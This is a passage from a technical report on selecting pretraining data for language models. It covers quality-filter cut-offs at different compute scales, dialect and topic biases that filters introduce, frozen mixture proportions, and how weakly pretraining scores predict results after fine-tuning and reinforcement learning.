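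Good filters can also select different documents. DCLM's filter and the BETR version aimed at the 39 benchmarks performed almost equally well on both groups of tests, but only 32% of their top-scoring documents were the same.

### How strict to be at each size

The best cut-off also depends on how much compute the final run will use. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) showed this with CLIP models, which learn to match images to captions. A standard filter kept the best 10% of a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs. When models trained on 128 million examples, counting repeats, the filtered data gave accuracy 7.5 points higher than the whole pool. Beyond about 450 million examples, the whole pool gave better results.

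By then, the models had seen each filtered pair about 35 times. Goyal and colleagues model the value of a pair as halving after a fixed number of repeats, so a new, mediocre pair eventually improves the model more than an excellent one it has already seen many times. But CLIP training compares each example with the others in its batch, so the point at which the filter stops helping may differ for language models.

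BETR shows a similar shift in language models without any repetition. Its developers kept the top 3%, 10%, 30% or 100% of tokens and fitted a formula for the best share:

percentage kept = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

where C is the number of operations in the training run. The formula gives 4% at 10²⁰ operations, 13% at 10²² and 22% at 10²³. For DCLM's 6.9-billion-parameter runs it gives 11%, close to the 10% that Li and colleagues chose with a different filter.

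Suppose a developer picks the cut-off with a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens. The formula gives a best share of about 4% for that model and 27% for a target run of 2.1 × 10²³ operations, as in the example near the start of the report. By the formula, copying the small model's cut-off would discard about 85% of the text that the large run should use. But the formula assumes that model size and token count grow together in the most efficient proportion. The best share grew much more slowly in experiments that trained a model of fixed size for longer, so 27% is probably too high for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion tokens.

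With enough compute, it may be best not to filter at all. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, compared a random sample of 670 million tokens from the crawl behind DCLM with five filtered versions of that sample. For models of 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered sample eventually gave a lower loss than all five. For a 15-million-parameter model, it showed no sign of doing so, even after 100 billion training tokens.

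Much of this probably comes from having so little data left after filtering. DCLM's full filter kept 2.1% of the sample, or 14 million tokens. A training run of 10 billion tokens passes over those tokens about 700 times, compared with only 15 times for the unfiltered sample.

Scarcity doesn't explain why large models tolerated so much bad text. When Mohri and colleagues added pages with their words in random order, the smallest model got worse, but a 330-million-parameter model trained for long enough usually got better. Shuffled pages still show which words occur together, and the larger model could apparently learn this while still learning normal word order. False statements in otherwise normal prose should do more harm, but the team found few of them. In a small check of pages related to exam questions, pages supporting the correct answer outnumbered those contradicting it by more than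 ten to one.

The larger the crawl, the more training it takes before filtering stops helping. For a 1-billion-parameter model, unfiltered data worked better than data filtered by the RefinedWeb rules after about one pass through 670 million unfiltered tokens, three passes through 2 billion, and ten through 10 billion. Extending the trend to all 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that a run would need about 10³⁰ operations before unfiltered data worked better. That is 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs as of 2025, so developers still have good reason to filter.

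All three studies suggest that small models and short runs favour filters that are too strict for large models. In DCLM, comparisons between kinds of filter were largely consistent across model sizes, but a cut-off chosen on small models is more likely to need loosening for large ones.

### What the filters remove

Most public filters start by discarding text that isn't in English. In the sample that Mohri and colleagues used, the English-language filter alone removed 72% of the tokens. Later steps change the mix of subjects in what remains. Penedo and colleagues found that the filtering for FineWeb-Edu greatly increased the share of pages about education, history and culture, and reduced the shares about business, law, entertainment and travel.

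Models trained on FineWeb-Edu predicted Wikipedia, academic papers and code better than models trained on the unfiltered version. They were worse at predicting Reddit posts and tweets in African American English. They were also worse at predicting text from 4chan and other extremist or abusive forums, though a developer may welcome that. None of the eight benchmarks that Penedo and colleagues used to compare datasets tests informal writing or dialect, so their experiments could not account for worse performance on such text when evaluating a score cut-off.

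Simple rules can remove even more dialect. C4's blocklist filter dropped every page that contained a listed word. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) found that this removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. African American English made up 0.07% of the remaining documents.

These figures rely on a program that estimates dialect from patterns in tweets and census data. In *Data Caricatures* (2025), human annotators checked texts that such a program had labelled as African American English and found that many of the mislabelled ones reflected other varieties of English. The removal rates are therefore approximate, although such errors are unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference.

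Training a classifier to favour a trusted set of edited prose can introduce a similar bias without a blocklist. Albalak and colleagues cite a 2022 study of a filter like GPT-3's, trained on Wikipedia, books and news. The study found that the filter's supposedly neutral score reflected a judgement about whose values to prefer.

A cut-off borrowed from English can be too strict for other languages. Turki and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on 103 billion tokens each of filtered French, Spanish, Arabic or Chinese. Keeping 15% of documents instead of the usual 10% raised average accuracy from 40.6% to 42.1% in French and from 38.6% to 39.0% in Spanish. Arabic has much less web text, so keeping only 10% meant repeating the kept text ten times. Accuracy was 37.0% with that filter and 37.6% with one that kept 56%. Only the French gain is clearly larger than the variation between repeated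 runs.

Turki and colleagues also filtered French pages with a classifier trained only on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic. Its ranking of the pages correlated at 0.88 with that of a classifier trained on French, and the resulting model was slightly more accurate (41.5% against 40.9%). They suggest that good writing may have similar embeddings across languages, but also that the classifiers may have learned the formatting of Wikipedia pages and instruction data. The second explanation is plausible because a layout that is common in the trusted set and rare on the web raises a page's score regardless of its content.

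The benchmark results can't resolve this either, because a classifier that had learned to find text resembling exam questions would also have done well. The trusted examples included questions from multilingual versions of MMLU and from Include, a test of regional knowledge, and the team evaluated the models on versions of both.

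## How one selection error affects the next selection stage

Developers usually filter their data before they search for a mixture with proxy models, and they make several more choices afterwards. *MiniCPM4* (2025) describes a typical sequence for a model with 8 billion parameters. Its developers filtered web pages, trained on 7 trillion tokens, and then trained on another 1.3 trillion while lowering the learning rate. They then trained the model on longer texts and fine-tuned it on instructions, and for a later version they added reinforcement learning. Other developers also search for a mixture after filtering, tune the training settings once they have the data, and pick one of several finished models to release.

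At each stage, developers choose from the data the previous stage kept, often using a different score and sometimes working in a different team. In their survey, Chen and colleagues describe the mixing strategies for different stages as fragmented and mostly independent of one another, and they leave planning across all stages to future research. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) predicts that such planning will become essential. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to plan this way: the usefulness of training data depends on the base model and how far its training has progressed, so a choice that is right at one stage can be wrong at the next.

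The fifth premise is that a good early choice stays good through the later stages. A bad early choice can take options away from those stages, go unnoticed because a later score has the same error, stay in place after circumstances change, or become training data for the next selector.

### Options that a filter removes

Suppose a crawl has 500 billion tokens of explanatory text and 500 billion of dialogue. A filter keeps 90% of the explanatory text and 20% of the dialogue. The developer plans a run of 2,000 billion tokens and allows at most four passes through any domain.

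| | Explanatory text | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens before filtering | 500B | 500B |
| Tokens after filtering | 450B | 100B |
| Largest possible share without the filter | 100% | 100% |
| Largest possible share with the filter | 90% | 20% |

Dialogue can't exceed 20% of the mixture, whatever the proxy results are. Explanatory text also has a cap, so the search is limited to dialogue shares between 10% and 20%. If the best share were 40%, the run would need 800 billion tokens of dialogue, which is eight passes through the filtered dialogue but only 1.6 through the unfiltered dialogue. The filter would have had to keep 40% of the dialogue to make this mixture possible.

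The proxy runs don't show the shortage of dialogue, because a run of 3 billion tokens is too small to use up the available dialogue at any share. The shortage appears only in the final optimisation, when the chosen share of dialogue equals its cap. A developer who sees this should check how the filter treats dialogue.

The filter also moves the starting point of the search. OlmixBase centres its swarm on the natural mixture, which it calculates from the available tokens, and penalises distance from it. Dialogue makes up 50% of the natural mixture before filtering and 18% afterwards, so the penalty for an even split rises from zero to 0.013 BPB. The filter therefore biases the search against dialogue even in a short run, where the cap has no effect.

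The dialogue that survives filtering can also be skewed by length. Nait Saada and colleagues found that one of their classifiers scored short documents as higher quality because the documents in its trusted set, OpenOrca, were shorter than those in the crawl. A filter like that could leave too few long documents for the stage that trains a model on long texts. This is an inference, since the study's models handled only 1,024 tokens at a time.

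Filtering before mixing is common, and the experiments in *LinMix* do this too. Instead of applying a single quality cut-off, the Olmo team drew more heavily on documents with better quality scores. *Olmo 3* reports that this did better than flat filtering at every level of repetition tested, in 1-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. But the team searched for the mixture on the assumption that each topic had its natural range of quality, and the quality weighting did not account for the balance of topics. They therefore had to test different ways of combining the mixture with the quality weighting.

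### When two scores share an error

How much information a second selection stage adds about a dataset depends on where its errors come from. Suppose a dataset's true value, measured from the average, follows a bell curve with a variance of 1, and each stage's score is the true value plus an error that also has a variance of 1. The dataset scores 2 at the filtering stage and 2 again in the mixture search.

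If the errors are independent, the best estimate of the true value is the sum of the scores divided by the number of scores plus one, or 4/3 = 1.33. If both stages use the same benchmark and have the same error, the mixture search repeats the earlier score, and the estimate is 2/2 = 1.0, the same as after one stage. If the errors have correlation ρ, the estimate is 4/(3 + ρ), so a correlation of 0.5 lowers it from 1.33 to 1.14.

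Using the same benchmark to choose which model to release repeats the error a third time. Three independent scores of 2 would raise the estimate to 1.5, but counting one score three times leaves it at 1.0.

A shared error also makes an inflated score harder to detect. After a first score of 2, the expected true value is 1, so a second score with an independent error would be 1 on average. The developer could infer from the drop that the first score was probably inflated (an instance of the optimiser's curse). With a shared error, the second score is 2 again, so there is no drop to notice.

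Two selection stages can rely on the same kinds of test. *Organize the Web* (2025) divided web text by topic and format and searched for mixtures that did well on MMLU and HellaSwag. It combined mixing with two quality filters, one of which was the FineWeb-Edu classifier. That classifier's developers had consulted both kinds of test when choosing a cut-off for their own dataset. Still, rebalancing the formats in the baseline data also improved scores on six of seven tasks that the search had not targeted.

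Two selection stages can also share an error when they use different benchmarks. If a filter favours pages laid out like exam questions and the mixture search evaluates models only on exams, both stages will overrate the same pages.

### Proportions frozen from an earlier search

Developers keep some early choices because repeating the search takes too much compute. The best-measured example is Olmix's mixture reuse, which treats all unchanged domains as a single domain after an update.

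Suppose three domains have shares of 25%, 25% and 50%, and the developer adds a fourth. The developer keeps the proportions among the first three fixed and searches only for how to split the data between those three combined and the new domain. If the split is 40% and 60%, the final shares are 10%, 10%, 20% and 60%.

Chen and colleagues tested five successive updates to a set of 24 web topics. They added 15 programming languages, added six other sources, revised one of these sources, removed another, and split the scientific PDFs by topic, which gave 64 domains. To compare several ways of updating the mixture, they trained 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens.

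| Method | Proxy runs in total | Improvement in BPB over natural proportions |
|---|---|---|
| New search after each update, large swarms | 832 | 12.2% |
| New search after each update, small swarms | 216 to 272 | 10.8% |
| Old proxy runs reused where possible | 268 | 11.4% |
| All unaffected proportions frozen | 216 | 11.6% |
| Most unaffected proportions frozen | 272 | 12.0% |

Freezing all the unaffected proportions kept 95% of the gain with 74% fewer proxy runs, and it did better than starting again with small swarms of runs. The errors from fitting a large mixture to few runs can therefore do more harm than slightly outdated proportions.

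Chen and colleagues also prove when freezing is safe. Let d be the distance between the frozen proportions and the best proportions after the update, and let κ measure how far the frozen and recomputed domains affect the same tasks, which they call coupling. Then

extra loss from freezing ≤ C₁ × κ × d

If the old mixture was the best one before the developer added new domains, and those domains should take a share n of the new mixture, then

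d ≤ C₂ × κ × n

Together, the two imply that the extra loss is at most C₁ × C₂ × κ² × n. Freezing therefore adds little loss if the new domains need only a small share or help with different tasks from the old ones. The proof assumes that the log-linear formula is exact and that each search finds its true minimum, and it doesn't give values for C₁ and C₂.

Coupling can cause problems when researchers add code to a collection of web topics. Web pages about software may have received a large share because they were the only data that helped with coding tasks. Once the dataset includes code, a smaller share may work better, but freezing keeps their share fixed relative to the other web topics. Chen and colleagues therefore recomputed the share of software pages when they added code. This is the "most frozen" version in the table.

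They also froze deliberately poor proportions, which they found by searching for the worst mixture instead of the best. The further the frozen proportions were from the best ones, the worse the resulting model. The 95% figure therefore applies to proportions that were good when chosen and had become slightly out of date. All the updates used the same 52 tasks to score mixtures, so the experiment can't show what happens when the score itself is wrong.

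The same problem arises when a training team tunes its settings after a data team has fixed the recipe, and it could also arise between phases of training. For the data collection released with DeMix, Li and colleagues planned three pretraining phases of about 14, 6 and 2 trillion tokens. They used their mixture search only for the last two phases and adjusted the first with basic general benchmarks, because they assumed that data quality matters less early in training. If that assumption is wrong, the error affects 64% of the tokens.

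### Selectors trained on selected data

The MiniCPM4 team used the results of short training runs to choose the examples that train their filter's classifier. They wanted evidence that their trusted examples improved a language model, instead of relying on human judgement. Training a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 100 billion tokens, which they considered the minimum for a reliable test, would take about 1,200 GPU-hours per dataset.

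They reduced this to 110 by starting with a model that had already trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. They trained it on 10 billion more, with 30% from the data under test and 70% from their usual mixture. The filter then developed in a loop:

1. Test many candidate sets of examples with short runs, and keep the sets that improve the model's scores.
2. Train a fastText classifier to tell these examples from raw web text.
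3. Filter web pages with the classifier, and test the result with another short run.
4. Use this feedback to revise the examples and settings, and train the next classifier on pages that the current one has labelled good or bad.

The team uses the same test to choose the examples and to judge the finished filter, so any bias in the test affects both. A short run also scores a whole set of examples at once, so it can't separate useful content from accidental features such as page layout, and the classifier may learn both. When the team trains the next classifier on pages the current one chose, an accidental feature can become more common among the positive examples.

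The reported results are good. The table compares the filtered English data, called UltraFineWeb, with two versions of FineWeb.

| Test | FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu | UltraFineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 25.2% | 34.6% | 35.7% |
| ARC-Easy | 59.2% | 70.0% | 70.6% |
| MMLU | 28.8% | 31.8% | 32.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 34.3% | 31.5% | 36.5% |
| HellaSwag | 42.9% | 42.2% | 42.8% |
| Average of nine tests | 42.3% | 44.6% | 45.9% |

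UltraFineWeb did better than FineWeb-Edu on all nine tests, but two thirds of its total gain over FineWeb came from the two ARC tests, both made up of school science questions. A filter that leans towards exam material would be expected to produce this pattern, but so would a filter that finds text that teaches science well. The claim that the loop tends to amplify its own mistakes is an inference from its design.

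The short runs also test the data at the end of training, but the team applied the finished filter to all their web data. Diao and colleagues found with CLIMB that the best mixture for continued training was more concentrated than the best one for training from scratch, and the same may be true of filters. The test also measures what the new data adds to the team's usual mixture, so a later change to that mixture could change which examples belong in the trusted set.

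### Repairs by later stages

Repeated selection can improve accuracy. Nait Saada and colleagues trained a classifier with OpenOrca as the trusted set and kept the top 20% of the crawl. They then used this 20% as the trusted set for a second classifier and kept the top 1% of its ranking. A model trained on the first selection reached 50.1% accuracy, and one trained on the second reached 53.8%.

This is evidence that a selector trained on selected data doesn't have to do harm. It is weaker evidence that the second round helped, because the cut-off also changed from 20% to 1%. Every page in the top 20% is five times as common in the new trusted set as in the crawl, so by the classifier formula from the previous section, a perfect second classifier would score all of these pages 5/6 and every other page zero. Its top 1% would then be a random sample of the top 20% and should train an equally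 good model.

The gain must then come from the second classifier being imperfect. It is a linear model, so its scores keep rising with distance from the decision boundary, and its top 1% may be much like the first classifier's top 1%. Training a model on the first classifier's top 1% would show whether the second round added anything.

*Organize the Web* gives a clearer example of a later selection stage correcting an earlier error. Data filtered with the FineWeb-Edu classifier scored 1.5 points lower on HellaSwag than randomly chosen data. Choosing a mixture of the filtered data turned this loss into a gain of 5 points. Mixing raised average performance by 2.0 points for FineWeb-Edu and by 1.0 for DCLM's filter. With the same domain shares, the two filters performed about equally well, which suggests that much of the difference between them came from the mix of subjects and formats each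 selected.

If a filter cuts a domain too far, a mixture search can correct the error by raising that domain's share, as long as enough of the domain is left. HellaSwag was one of the two tests the search targeted, so the repair shows what is possible when a developer knows what needs fixing.

Developers who have kept the original crawl can also change the filter partway through a run. *Apertus* (2025), a report on a multilingual model, describes updating the data mixture with newer and better quality filters once training was running smoothly. In the second stage, the developers switched to a smaller, higher-scoring part of FineWeb-Edu and added English pages from the top 33% of another quality ranking. Such a change can't undo earlier training, but it limits the original filter's influence to the early tokens.

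### Scores before and after fine-tuning

Data teams usually compare pretrained models, but most users only use fine-tuned ones. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) tested how well comparisons between pretrained models predict comparisons between the same models after fine-tuning. They trained models of 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures, which differed in their sources of web text and code and in the share of each. They then fine-tuned every model on the same instruction data and measured accuracy on 20 benchmarks before and after.

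For each benchmark, the correlation across the nine mixtures between accuracy before and after fine-tuning averaged about 0.5 for the smaller models and 0.6 for the larger ones. If the scores follow a bell curve, the accuracies before fine-tuning would correctly predict which of two mixtures scores higher after fine-tuning for about 67% of pairs with the smaller models and 70% with the larger ones.

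The correlation varied a lot between benchmarks. Tests of science and common sense mostly predicted well, with average correlations above 0.5 at both sizes. The correlation was below 0.3 on MultiRC and on WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. On two other tests, it was negative at the smaller size. These figures are imprecise because there were only nine mixtures. For a single benchmark with a correlation of 0.6, the 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.9.

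Pretraining scores were even less predictive of fine-tuned scores on a different test. The correlation between a mixture's pretraining score on one science test and its fine-tuned score on another averaged −0.15 at 240 million parameters and 0.25 at 1 billion. A developer who uses one benchmark from a category to choose a mixture therefore can't assume that the fine-tuned model will do well on the others.

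The study also found a data choice whose effect reversed with model size. On tests of whether one statement follows from another, using FineWeb-Edu instead of RefinedWeb raised accuracy by 5.0 points at 240 million parameters but lowered it by 4.4 points at 1 billion. Fine-tuning reduced this reversal but did not remove it. On science questions, FineWeb-Edu raised accuracy at both sizes, by 2.1 and 2.5 points.

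A developer who chooses a mixture before fine-tuning can lose little even when scores before and after fine-tuning are weakly correlated. If fine-tuning brings all the mixtures to nearly the same score, noise determines their order, but the choice hardly matters. With nine mixtures and a correlation of 0.6, the mixture that looks best before fine-tuning ends up 0.59 standard deviations below the true best on average. That is 0.3 points if the standard deviation of the fine-tuned scores is half a point, and 1.8 points if it is 3 points.

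### Why perplexity did worse than guessing

In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) compared 50 variants of a 1-billion-parameter model, each trained on 100 billion tokens. For various pretraining scores, they checked how often the better-scoring of two variants was also better after fine-tuning. The three columns of results cover commonsense questions, questions with a retrieved document, and questions answered from memory.

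| Score before fine-tuning | Commonsense | With a document | From memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on the Pile | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Perplexity on passages removed from the text | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Accuracy on commonsense questions | 57% | 57% | 53% |
| Accuracy on questions with a document | 70% | 77% | 70% |
| Accuracy on questions from memory | 44% | 45% | 47% |

Ordinary perplexity was a worse predictor than chance. Accuracy on questions that came with a document was the best predictor for two of the three kinds of task and practically tied for best on the third, commonsense questions. For questions answered from memory, accuracy on the same kind of question before fine-tuning was useless as a predictor.

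Only 15 of the 50 variants changed the data, through the mixture, the length of the documents or the labels attached to them. The other 35 differed only in the learning rate and the training objective, and some of these learned to fill gaps in a text instead of predicting the next token. Gap-filling models tend to have poor ordinary perplexity, yet many did well after fine-tuning. The result is therefore a reason not to use perplexity to compare models with different objectives, but it is much weaker evidence against using loss to choose between mixtures.

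Zeng and colleagues also trained a classifier on all five scores, and it ordered 73% to 75% of pairs correctly. Its accuracy was close to 50% for the fifth of pairs with the smallest differences after fine-tuning and about 90% for the fifth with the largest. A developer would have had to fine-tune the classifier's top seven or eight variants to be sure of including the best one.

### A test closer to the final use

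Other scores may predict performance on open-ended tasks better than multiple-choice accuracy does. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, found that public models' accuracy on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU correlated only weakly with how well their fine-tuned versions gave medical advice. A pretrained model can't answer requests for such advice properly, so they tested whether it could recognise a good answer.

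For each request, one language model wrote an answer that met every item on a list of requirements and a second answer of similar length that broke a few of them. Another language model checked both. A pretrained model's score was the share of pairs in which it gave the better answer a higher probability. On a test of following complex instructions, this score correlated at 0.91 with the fine-tuned models' performance. It also correctly predicted that a 4-billion-parameter model would overtake a 7-billion-parameter model after reinforcement learning.

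The models in this comparison ranged from 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters. A wide range of ability makes a high correlation easier to reach, as does including poor mixtures. Telling two mixtures apart using models of the same size is much harder, and it is unknown how useful the test is for models with 30 million parameters.

### From fine-tuning to reinforcement learning

Developers often follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning for models that solve problems step by step, which again raises the question of whether scores before a stage predict scores after it. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks. In one set of experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, scores after fine-tuning explained 43% of the variation in scores after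 reinforcement learning. This corresponds to a correlation of 0.66, or to ranking about 73% of pairs of models correctly.

In some of the failures, fine-tuning choices that raised the score before reinforcement learning did not improve the final score after it, or even lowered it. Fine-tuning on the shortest examples raised scores faster than fine-tuning on random ones, but led to a significantly lower final score. When a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model was fine-tuned on the same examples repeatedly, its score before reinforcement learning kept improving for up to four passes, but its final score stopped improving after two. For a Qwen3 model, more fine-tuning raised the score before reinforcement learning and lowered the final one.

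Kang and colleagues found two better predictors of final scores, which raised the rank correlation with those scores by up to 0.5. One is the loss on held-out worked solutions, which rises when a model has overfitted. The other is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in many attempts. This second predictor makes sense because their form of reinforcement learning makes progress on a problem only if at least one attempt succeeds.

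In another experiment with Qwen3, using more fine-tuning examples substantially improved the intermediate scores but did not change the final scores. The intermediate scores were therefore useless for predicting the final scores in that experiment, but a poor choice of how many examples to use would not have lowered the final scores either.

### Errors across the whole sequence

Researchers have measured several of the links between selection stages, but no published experiment seems to follow one data error from the filter to the finished model.

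| Link | Measured | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Filter to mixture | A mixture search can offset a filter's bias (*Organize the Web*) | How much performance a lost domain would have added |
| Old mixture to new mixture | Five updates kept 95% of the gain (Chen and colleagues) | The effect of freezing proportions chosen with a bad score |
| Data to training settings | Tuning can change the best recipe, in models of up to 1 billion parameters | The same effect in larger models |
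| Selected data to next selector | A second, stricter round raised accuracy (Nait Saada and colleagues) | Whether MiniCPM4's loop amplifies its own mistakes |
| Pretraining to fine-tuning | Correlation of 0.5 to 0.6 over nine mixtures (Fan and colleagues) | Agreement at large scale |
| Fine-tuning to reinforcement learning | Correlation of 0.66 in one set-up (Kang and colleagues) | Whether differences in pretraining data carry over in the same way |

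Combining the correlations between stages gives a rough idea of how selection errors could accumulate. For example, the correlation might be 0.9 between the scores of 30-million-parameter proxies and a larger model, 0.6 between that model's scores before and after fine-tuning, and 0.66 between its scores after fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning. If each stage's result depended on the earlier ones only through the score just before it, the overall correlation would be the product, 0.36, and the proxies would put about 62% of pairs in the right final order.

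This is an illustration, not an estimate, because the three figures come from different models and tests, and the last was measured by varying the fine-tuning rather than the pretraining data. The true correlation would be higher if good data gives a model abilities that the intermediate scores don't reflect. Averages over many benchmarks may also be more stable than the single benchmarks used to get the 0.6.

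A developer could test this directly by starting with two filters, one of them deliberately biased. After each filter, the developer would run a separate mixture search, tune the training settings, and fine-tune the resulting model, recording the gap between the two models at every stage. The gap would shrink if later stages repair the error and grow if errors compound. With 1-billion-parameter models and 100 billion tokens each, the two main pretraining runs would take about 0.6% of the compute of the 7-billion-parameter run in the example near the start of the report. Repeating them with several random seeds would take only a few per cent.
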